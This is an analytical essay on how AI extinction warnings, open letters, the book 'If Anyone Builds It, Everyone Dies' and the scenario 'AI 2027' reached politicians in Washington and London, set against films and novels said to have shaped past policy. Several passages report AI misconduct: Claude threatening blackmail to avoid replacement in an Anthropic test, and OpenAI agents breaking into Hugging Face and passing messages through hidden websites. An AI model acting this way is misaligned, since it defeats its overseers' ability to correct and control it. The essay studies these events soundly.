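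Almost any review, however hostile, repeats the book's title, which contains its main claim. People who read only Marche's attack still learned that two authors expect AI to kill everyone. After three months, MIRI judged that the press now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Both claims may be true, but MIRI made them while asking for donations, and the press had other reasons to mention the subject, including *AI 2027*.

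### A prince, a populist and two godfathers of AI

On October 22, 2025, five weeks after the book came out, FLI released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The organizers kept the statement to 30 words so that people with little else in common could sign.

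Besides Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the letter's first signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope on AI, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, and O'Brien reported that FLI had sought them out to appeal to Trump's supporters while Trump's own staff were loosening limits on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also wrote to the heads of the major American AI companies, though he did not expect them to sign.

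| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2025, first reports | more than 700 |
| October 22, 2025, that evening | more than 15,000 |
| End of October 2025 | almost 65,000 |
| June 2026 | 134,015 |

The first figure comes from Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. The next two come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose title rounds "almost 65,000" up to "over 65,000". The last comes from FLI's list of its open letters. FLI checks e-mail addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, but it directly confirms the identities of only some signatories. An earlier version of FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* gave a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition with the same text.

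The opening list in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), begins with Bengio and Hinton, and Prince Harry does not appear until several paragraphs later. O'Brien, Semafor and Daily Sabah all named the prince before any AI researcher. Fortune ran O'Brien's article under a headline saying that the signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world". The statement itself doesn't mention destruction, and its preamble lists extinction as the last of several concerns.

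The signatories had different reasons. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". A short text makes a broad coalition possible, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories expect a catastrophe.

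In February 2026, FLI started Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation. In March, a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published a declaration of "pro-human" principles. 80,000 Hours turned the extinction scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book into the third long video on its channel. It interviewed Soares for five hours, but also included people with other views and explained where its own team disagreed with the book. One viewer found the video too technical for a general audience. Yudkowsky also appears in a documentary by Daniel Roher, which the Sundance and SXSW festivals selected. MIRI had no part in producing it, according to *MIRI Newsletter #125*.

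The industry's response grew harsher too. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a blog in the alleged attacker's name included a post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post is a reason to ask how such a stark message affects unstable readers, but it doesn't show that the book caused the attack.

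### Do endorsers change minds?

The order of names in the October coverage is good evidence that fame attracts journalists. There is less evidence that it attracts the public directly. Hank Green asked his followers to watch the second 80,000 Hours video, but this had no clear effect on its views. Nobody seems to have tested the same AI warning with and without a celebrity's name.

The little research on belief suggests that a messenger's authority adds less than campaigners might hope. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, then showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The argument that appealed to expert opinion was the least effective at raising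 estimates, behind even a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

A reader offered a good explanation, which is that the experts may have sounded reassuring. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at perhaps 5%, but the participants' own average was 24%. The researchers described the poll as casual and found many of the answers hard to interpret. The argument also cited anonymous experts, who may impress people less than Hinton does.

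A larger experiment on other subjects found no effect of authority either. Its 1,601 American participants read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that a human policy expert had written the text, and nearly everyone who saw a label about the author believed it. The messages shifted participants' views by almost ten percentage points on average, but the labels made no significant difference to the size of that shift.

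Researchers have had more success with telling people how many experts agree, which can change attitudes on some scientific questions. AI campaigners cannot simply copy this, because AI experts disagree about extinction. But a long list of eminent signatories may still look like a consensus, because readers don't see who would have refused to sign.

The message may matter more than the messenger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilizing the public in every demographic group, while jobs and risks to children were the strongest. Extinction may still attract the most attention, since a claim can fascinate people without moving them to write to a representative. But if the finding holds, campaigns have often used their most famous endorsers to promote the theme least likely to make people act.

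Polls taken around the campaigns do not settle the question. FLI released one at the same time as its October 2025 statement, so the poll can only show what people thought beforehand. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development, from which Tegmark claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% would include anyone who was unsure or who merely wanted some regulation.

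FLI's next poll, of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, found that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. But the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results can't be compared with October's. Even if the questions had been identical, a campaign's effect would be hard to separate from that of other recent events, because the 2023 letters came a few months after ChatGPT and the October statement came five weeks after the book. To isolate a campaign's effect, pollsters would need to question the same people before and after it, and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not.

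### Fame and expertise

Critics can fairly object that Prince Harry knows no more about neural networks than most people do. The objection was even stronger in 2014, when the best-known warnings came from a physicist and two businessmen. Campaigners reply that leading researchers have since joined them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* noted that the October signatories included the two most cited scientists of all time, and FLI said they also included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

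That answers the objection to the list, but not the objection to the coverage, which led with the prince. Expertise in building AI also doesn't guarantee good judgment about its long-term effects on society. Hinton and Bengio understand how these systems learn far better than most of their critics do, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligence. Their support is a strong reason to take the danger seriously, but a weaker reason to accept any particular probability or date.

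A list of signatures also leaves out people who declined to sign. Some of them think the danger is exaggerated. Others may agree but be unwilling to say so. When MIRI showed its book manuscript to members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff, many refused to comment publicly, often after praising it in private.

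## When do politicians cite AI scenarios, and what follows?

Legislators in Washington and London now discuss whether people could lose control of AI, but they rarely name a scenario when they do. A scenario can influence an official at four levels, and each needs different evidence:

1. The official has read it. The only evidence is usually the official's own word.
2. The official names it in public, which leaves a record that anyone can search.
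3. The official borrows its ideas. This is hard to prove, because most of the ideas in AI scenarios have several sources.
4. The official acts on it, for example by proposing a law. Proving this means showing that the official would otherwise have done something else.

Officials don't have to pass through these levels in order, since they can borrow an idea without having heard of the scenario behind it.

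### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

US Vice President JD Vance is the most senior politician to say he has read *AI 2027*. In 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't give its title, so he clearly reached the first level but only just the second. The remark still became one of the scenario's credentials. More than a year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) mentioned it when introducing the authors' plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

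Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

One critic took this answer as proof that the scenario had backfired. The critic argued that most readers saw a warning about competition with China, because that conflict drives the plot and only American AI turns out to be trustworthy, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same goal. A defender replied that Washington had thought about new technology in terms of beating China for more than a decade, so it was a great success for a single piece of writing that a vice president would even consider a pause.

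The defender is right about Washington, but this weakens both arguments. If Vance already worried about China, the scenario didn't create that worry. Without an earlier answer to compare, nobody can tell whether the scenario made him more open to a pause. Officials in the story face the same dilemma he does, but he didn't mention how the "race" ending turns out.

There is no sign that Vance acted on what he read. The administration he serves has loosened its controls on chip exports, and The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School as saying that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force.

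### A hearing on China, with a clip from *The Matrix*

On June 25, 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI. Nobody names *AI 2027* in the 78-page official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, instead played a clip from the film *The Matrix* in which, he explained, the last of humankind fights an AI army that has escaped human control. He called this "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call for Congress. He also announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

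Other members asked about dangers central to *AI 2027*. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked if a country that lost control of its AI, whether the United States or another, could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development, which is how the AI in the scenario becomes superintelligent. But he wanted to know how America could "harness" such research while keeping China from doing the same.

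These questions do not show that anyone had borrowed from the scenario. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had discussed many of the same ideas a year earlier, and two of the three witnesses raised them themselves. Jack Clark of Anthropic repeated his employer's phrase about a country of geniuses. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said America was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time" toward superintelligence. Tokuda began her question by crediting his testimony.

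Beall had prepared a starker line, that the race to superintelligence could only be survived, not won, but he left it out of his spoken remarks. He did suggest a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, but quickly assured the committee that he wasn't proposing to send any "Facebook friend requests".

None of the texts that members mentioned were scenarios. Ro Khanna cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on tax rules that favor hiring people over robots. Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. He asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because the companies building AI were studying such behavior and publishing the results. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

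Beall said that in 2018, while working at the Pentagon, he watched Xi Jinping's New Year's speech and noticed Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* on the shelf behind Xi. He considered this a very clear sign that China's leaders took AI seriously. They may well have, but the book's presence doesn't show that Xi had read it. The book is also a popular introduction to machine learning, not a scenario.

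At least one well-known forecast entered the record incorrectly. Amodei's 10% to 20% forecast was for unemployment, but Tokuda cited it as a possible "loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs".

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the lawmakers had shown an awareness of AI that would have been unthinkable months earlier. It also said this optimism might be wishful thinking, because Congress was close to banning states from regulating AI for ten years. The following week, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. The newsletter had already reported that Republican senators and a Republican governor opposed it, so the vote is poor evidence that members had become afraid of superintelligence.

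### What peers quote in the House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, discussed advanced AI several times in early 2026. The table covers four of those discussions, as recorded in Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record.

| Date | Subject | What speakers cited | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | A warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI that evades human control | The 2023 extinction statement and pause letter, remarks by company leaders, the film *Ex Machina* | The AI Security Institute tests new models, and a single AI law would be difficult |
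| January 22 | Britain's preparedness for AI | *AI 2027*, the MI5 warning | The institute works with international partners |
| January 29 | An international moratorium on superintelligence | Two essays by Amodei, a report by the institute, a survey of AI researchers | Britain should aim to lead in AI |
| February 3 | When superintelligence will arrive | The International AI Safety Report, the head of the International Monetary Fund, a forecast by Elon Musk | The government will legislate where necessary |

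The January 22 session is a clear case of the second level. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer asked how the government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The minister described the work of the AI Security Institute and did not mention the scenario. Listeners who hadn't heard of *AI 2027* could not have learned from this exchange that it is a story with two endings.

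Campaigners helped shape what the peers said. Lord Fairfax opened the January 8 debate by thanking ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech. Baroness Ritchie credited the group's briefings. Hansard (2026) shows that Lord Hunt also thanked the group on January 29, when he asked for a moratorium.

Many speakers relied on the same few quotations. On January 8, three of them cited the extinction statement, and Baroness Cass said she could "discard some of my quotes" because the others had already used them. She did not say where she had found hers, but politicians who cite the same text may have got it from one briefing, so counting citations can exaggerate how many found it independently.

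Peers also cited texts for purposes their authors had not intended. The Bishop of Hereford mentioned Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it "machines of love and grace", in a speech that ended by urging a moratorium. Lord Hunt quoted Amodei's darker essay, published that week, in support of the same proposal. Its warning about "almost unimaginable power" supported his case, but Amodei had not called for a moratorium.

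Politicians in a debate can drop hedges even faster than newspapers do. Hansard (2026) records that on February 3 the minister Lord Leong said there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger, who had asked the question, then thanked him as though he had said that people expected superintelligence within "the next couple of years". She had presented the view of some experts as a general expectation and shortened the timeline from four years to two. A few minutes later, Lord Ranger claimed instead that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Neither he nor the minister named a survey.

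It is as hard to trace where politicians get their ideas about AI in London as in Washington. Baroness Foster said on January 8 that modern AI is "grown" rather than built piece by piece, so not even its developers understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and she may have got it from the book. But Beall had told Congress almost the same thing in June 2025, before the book came out. Foster also cited a recent conference in Kuala Lumpur whose declaration urged parliaments to set common rules for AI. As she described it, the declaration was about responsible use and international cooperation and did not mention a catastrophe.

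None of these debates changed policy. Lord Leong said the MI5 warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios" but about responsibility. A minister answered Lord Hunt by arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Several peers who took the danger seriously doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but impossible in the short term with President Trump in the White House, and Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable.

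### Congress reacts to a resignation

Jacob Coxon's posts of September 8, 2026, reached a huge audience overnight and drew a much faster response from American politicians. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee.

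Some members took the opportunity to promote existing plans. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had introduced a bill with Moran, the Republican who asked about automated research in 2025. It would require developers to include a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Moran responded more cautiously to Coxon, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking.

Other members were not persuaded. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would spare other committees' staff from learning about AI. House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House was due to meet on only four more days before the November election.

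The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed a bigger effect, crediting the posts with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together on one bill. The timing makes this very unlikely. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported early on September 10 that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune already had a bill "in-the-works", and that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft. Coxon's first post had appeared only a day and a half earlier, and senators don't usually negotiate and circulate a bill that quickly.

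The posts may have hurried the three senators, since Klobuchar said that "we need to act now and not wait" and Gold's sources thought the bill might appear the following week. Coxon had accused companies of racing toward a superintelligence that could kill everyone, but the bill addressed a different danger. Cruz said it was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which people could cause by misusing AI they still controlled.

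In the days after the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, which would address Coxon's warning more directly. It is unclear whether the posts prompted the bill. Sanders had also written to three AI chief executives to ask them to stop, using their own public statements as his argument. He seems to have relied more on what company leaders said than on any scenario.

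Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, he invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. In 2023, by contrast, the Senate invited technology executives to its AI forums and asked them which rules they could accept.

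By early December, none of these efforts had produced a law. Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar said the next Congress should prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

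Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. Newsweek's headline, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), made this sound like an official declaration, which a senator has no power to make.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three other proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. That resembles what the *AI 2027* authors proposed in July, but Amodei and Pachocki had also called for slower development. It is unclear how far Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had got with their bill by then.

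### What else could explain the response?

In these cases, no law, vote or bill in the public record clearly resulted from a scenario. Coxon's posts more likely changed what politicians did, but they were a warning and an accusation rather than a scenario. Even their clearest effect was on how many members spoke up and how soon. Several other causes could explain much of the activity.

AI incidents are the most convincing of these. Sanders said his briefing would cover "the recent incident", meaning the escape of OpenAI's agents. Six research groups had just reported that the agents passed messages through at least ten previously undisclosed websites.

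But the break-in at Hugging Face had been in the news since July, so incidents alone don't explain why so many members of Congress spoke up in the same few days. Solender traced the frenzy to Coxon's posts, though these don't fully explain it either, because earlier resignations from AI companies had caused no comparable rush. Most likely, the incidents made members more willing to believe a warning, and Coxon's posts gave them a reason to respond that week.

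Politicians on both sides of the Atlantic also kept bringing up Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Clark described its plot to the House committee. Researchers gave Claude a job at a fictional company and let it read e-mails implying that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace Claude with another AI. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test and that nobody had yet seen such behavior in the real world.

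The story changed as politicians repeated it. In the Lords, Lord Goldsmith called the executive a "managing engineer", and the bishop spoke of "super AI" that had threatened its programmers. An experiment like this may appeal to legislators more than a scenario does because it is just as dramatic and they can cite it as something an AI actually did.

Lobbying also explains a good deal, though it is partly how scenarios reach politicians. ControlAI helped write at least one speech, and MIRI showed members of Congress its book before publication. Companies lobby too, and an alarm that began with a critic of OpenAI became an argument for the law OpenAI preferred. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for national safety rules and wrote that the policy window was "open, for now". The Next Web noted that OpenAI wanted rules based on requirements it said it already met, while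 a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending money to oppose state regulation.

Voters' concern is a weaker explanation for the talk of extinction. Members of the House of Lords don't face elections, yet they repeatedly discussed superintelligence eight months before Coxon's posts. Beall did tell the House committee that polls showed Americans were worried and wanted federal rules. In September 2026, with an election less than two months away, many Democrats promised to act if they won a majority. But the AI-related bill that House leaders scheduled for a vote was narrowly about data centers, which fits what voters had told pollsters about electricity prices.

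Rivalry with China helps explain which ideas politicians acted on. Vance cited it as a reason to doubt a pause, and Moran turned a question about automated research into one about staying ahead. The rivalry doesn't fully explain inaction, because the British government also rejected a moratorium while talking mostly about growth and investment. But in Washington it made some bills much easier to propose than others. At the hearing where Krishnamoorthi showed *The Matrix*, he and the committee's Republican chairman introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI, while his AGI Safety Act was still a plan.

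## Have dramatized catastrophes changed policy before?

No AI scenario had clearly produced a law by December 2026, but people hoping for one to do so can point to older stories. Various writers credit a television film with helping to bring about an arms treaty, a movie about a teenage hacker with a presidential order on computer security, and a thriller with a program to defend American cities against germ attacks. Each story troubled a president, but officials also had other reasons to act, and in two of the cases they were already working on the problem.

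### *The Day After*

The ABC network broadcast *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. The film follows ordinary people around Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into nuclear war. A farming family is preparing for a wedding when the missiles are launched. Most of the main characters are killed by the blasts, radiation sickness or squatters, and the government can only advise farmers to scrape off their poisoned topsoil.

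About 100 million people watched the film, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, Overpeck's (2012) history of its reception. Both sides of the nuclear debate helped draw that audience. Groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and sent out discussion kits. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives denounced the film before they had seen it, and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime. Overpeck thinks the controversy increased the audience, which was tens of millions larger than expected.

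Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David nearly six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for October 10, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", words often quoted by people who believe that the film changed history. He also wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On November 18, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by arguing that it showed why his policies had to continue. His secretary of state, George Shultz, made much the same argument on ABC right after the broadcast.

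Admirers of the film link it to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed four years later, in December 1987. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Lowry wrote in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". The television producer David Craig makes a similar claim in the subtitle of his book, which he discussed in GBH's *Forty Years After "The Day After"* (2023).

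Reagan's decisions at the time don't support a direct link between the film and the treaty. He went ahead with new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and three days after the broadcast the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on such weapons. Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The treaty's central idea was also older than the film. In November 1981, Reagan had proposed eliminating the most important of these missiles. The change by 1987 was mainly on the Soviet side, where Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

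Reagan became more willing to reassure the Soviet Union in late 1983, but he had reasons other than the film. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan's 1983 war scare* (2013), Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders were growing paranoid about an attack. In early November they may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for preparations for one. In the diary entry where he planned to take over the film's message, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He also described a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. The film, the exercise and the briefing all fell within six weeks, so we can't tell from their order which affected him most.

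Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans, denies that any of them influenced Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union. Weinberg has a reason to protect his former employer's reputation, but Reagan's diary supports his account better than it supports the claims of the film's admirers. *The Day After* probably deepened the horror of nuclear war that Reagan already felt, but there is no good evidence that it changed any of his decisions.

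### Did the film change viewers' minds?

Researchers knew weeks ahead that a huge audience would watch the film on the same night, so they could question people before and after it. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and others after it. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll, apparently the same survey, found no change in support for the freeze movement. In another poll, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the film than before it, and fewer thought war likely.

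These results surprised campaigners on both sides, but support for the freeze had little room to grow, since by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already favored one in some polls. Pollsters who called the same night also couldn't detect opinions that changed slowly. Anyone who kept watching ABC saw Shultz defend the government's policy before a pollster interviewed them, so late calls may have measured the combined effect of the film and the rebuttal.

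For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked about more than policy, including how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help to prevent it. They concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. The polls and this survey are compatible, because a film can make people think harder about a danger without changing what they want the government to do.

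Viewers often saw their own opinions confirmed in the film. On a television news program, a family that supported the nuclear freeze called it a slap in the face for complacent people, while a family that supported deterrence called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. The panic that psychiatrists had predicted never came, and hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* that the film had something to do with how they would vote, while another called it a flop that his friends had soon stopped discussing.

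*The Day After* didn't make Americans as a whole think nuclear war was more likely either. In a master's thesis, Powell found that their expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out.

### *WarGames* and the order on computer security

The evidence of an effect on policy is better for *WarGames*, a hit film from the summer of 1983. In it, a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into the military's missile-warning system and nearly starts a nuclear war.

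Reagan saw *WarGames* because he knew one of its writers. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lawrence Lasker recalls that the Reagans came to his parents' dinner parties when he was a boy. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade, called her office the next day and arranged a screening at Camp David.

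Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, traces what happened next:

1. On Saturday, June 4, 1983, the day after the film opened, Reagan watched it.
2. The following Wednesday he interrupted a White House meeting about missiles to recount the plot. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"
3. Vessey's staff put the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told the president that the problem was "much worse than you think".
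4. Memos, studies and working groups followed. On September 17, 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed a directive known as NSDD-145.

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the head of the NSA responsible for the security of government communications and computers. It covered unclassified information if its loss could harm national security, and directed the government to help private companies protect their sensitive systems.

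Kaplan's account is weakest where it links Vessey's answer to the working groups. A memo attached to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows that a National Security Council aide, Ken de Graffenreid, had convened a group to rewrite an order that President Carter issued in 1977. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The memo doesn't mention the film, Vessey or the president's question. It describes the work as revising an existing policy, which agencies often do without a film to prompt them.

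But the memo also contains some evidence that the film influenced the policy. Carter's order was about protecting telecommunications, and the memo's author noted that the new draft added computer systems, which "significantly changes the scope". One would expect that change if *WarGames* had prompted the revision, but also if the NSA had shaped it, since the agency stood to gain authority over other agencies' computers. Real hackers were in the news that August too, after the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

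The president's question probably gave officials who already wanted a broader policy a good reason to press for it. They may have produced a similar directive without the film, but perhaps later or with less high-level support.

Congress seems to have responded to the film more openly. According to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, committees watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and people described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. That is only weak evidence that the directive would have been issued without the film, because the film may have influenced both the directive and the subcommittee's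 recommendations.

The directive's main feature did not last. Critics attacked the directive almost at once, according to the NSA's own history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999). Many members of Congress did not want an agency of spies to oversee civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress gave the Commerce Department responsibility for computer security outside classified work. According to Kaplan, the issue then disappeared from high-level politics until the mid-1990s, when a series of real intrusions surprised officials.

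Experts already knew about the danger in 1983. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around inside it. The chief scientist of the network that became the internet begged his superiors not to burden the project with security. Thirteen years after Ware's warning, Lasker and his co-writer asked him if their plot was plausible, and he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home. The warning reached the president through WarGames, 16 years after Ware first gave it. The scholar David Kirby calls this the "WarGames Effect", in which scientists advise filmmakers so that a story will frighten people into taking a problem seriously.

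### *The Cobra Event* and germ warfare

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a scientist in New York releases an engineered virus that drives its victims to claw out their own eyes. According to Michael Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, a molecular biologist at a 1997 retreat for prominent people urged President Bill Clinton to read the novel. It badly frightened Clinton, and he began pressing it on others.

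Clinton himself confirmed that the book had affected him. In an interview transcript released by the White House (1999), he said he had learned from futuristic novels that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". When the reporters asked which of Preston's books had impressed him, he named *The Cobra Event*.

In May 1998, President Clinton announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines against a biological attack. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the program an "exaggerated response to a work of science fiction" that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) also said the administration's fears began when that book appeared on the president's reading list.

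The government's concern about biological attacks began before the novel came out. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also tried to spread anthrax. The same year Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. In 1996 Congress passed a law to train local emergency crews for chemical and biological attacks. Clinton's own interest seems to be older still. In the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he repeats a joke by his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, that nobody around Clinton had thought about the subject when he started talking about it six years earlier, in 1993. The interview was about weapons of mass destruction in general, however, so Clinton may not have been talking about germs in particular at that time.

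The novel may explain why Clinton gave so much attention to biological weapons in 1998. Nerve gas had killed people in Tokyo and an engineered plague had killed nobody, but a president who had just read about such a plague in gruesome detail could easily have found it the more urgent danger. Tversky and Kahneman would predict this effect, but no public document shows how Clinton would have divided the money if he had not read the novel.

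Money spent because of a novel can still be useful. In 2001 an attacker mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the government drew on its new stockpile of antibiotics. But anthrax is caused by a bacterium that armies had studied for decades, which was nothing like Preston's fictional virus.

### Two warnings with less to show

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues began a publicity campaign about nuclear winter. They had calculated that even a fairly small war would send up enough smoke from burning cities to block sunlight, freeze crops and perhaps end the human species. Sagan described the danger in a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the technical paper appeared in *Science*. He also joined the panel that ABC broadcast after the film.

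American policy did not change. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter made deterrence and missile defense more important, much the same answer Reagan had planned to give to *The Day After*. Other climate scientists soon calculated milder cooling, so critics could say that Sagan had publicized a worst case. The campaign may have had more influence in Moscow. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to Soviet leaders to act, although he was recalling decisions that he had many other motives for making.

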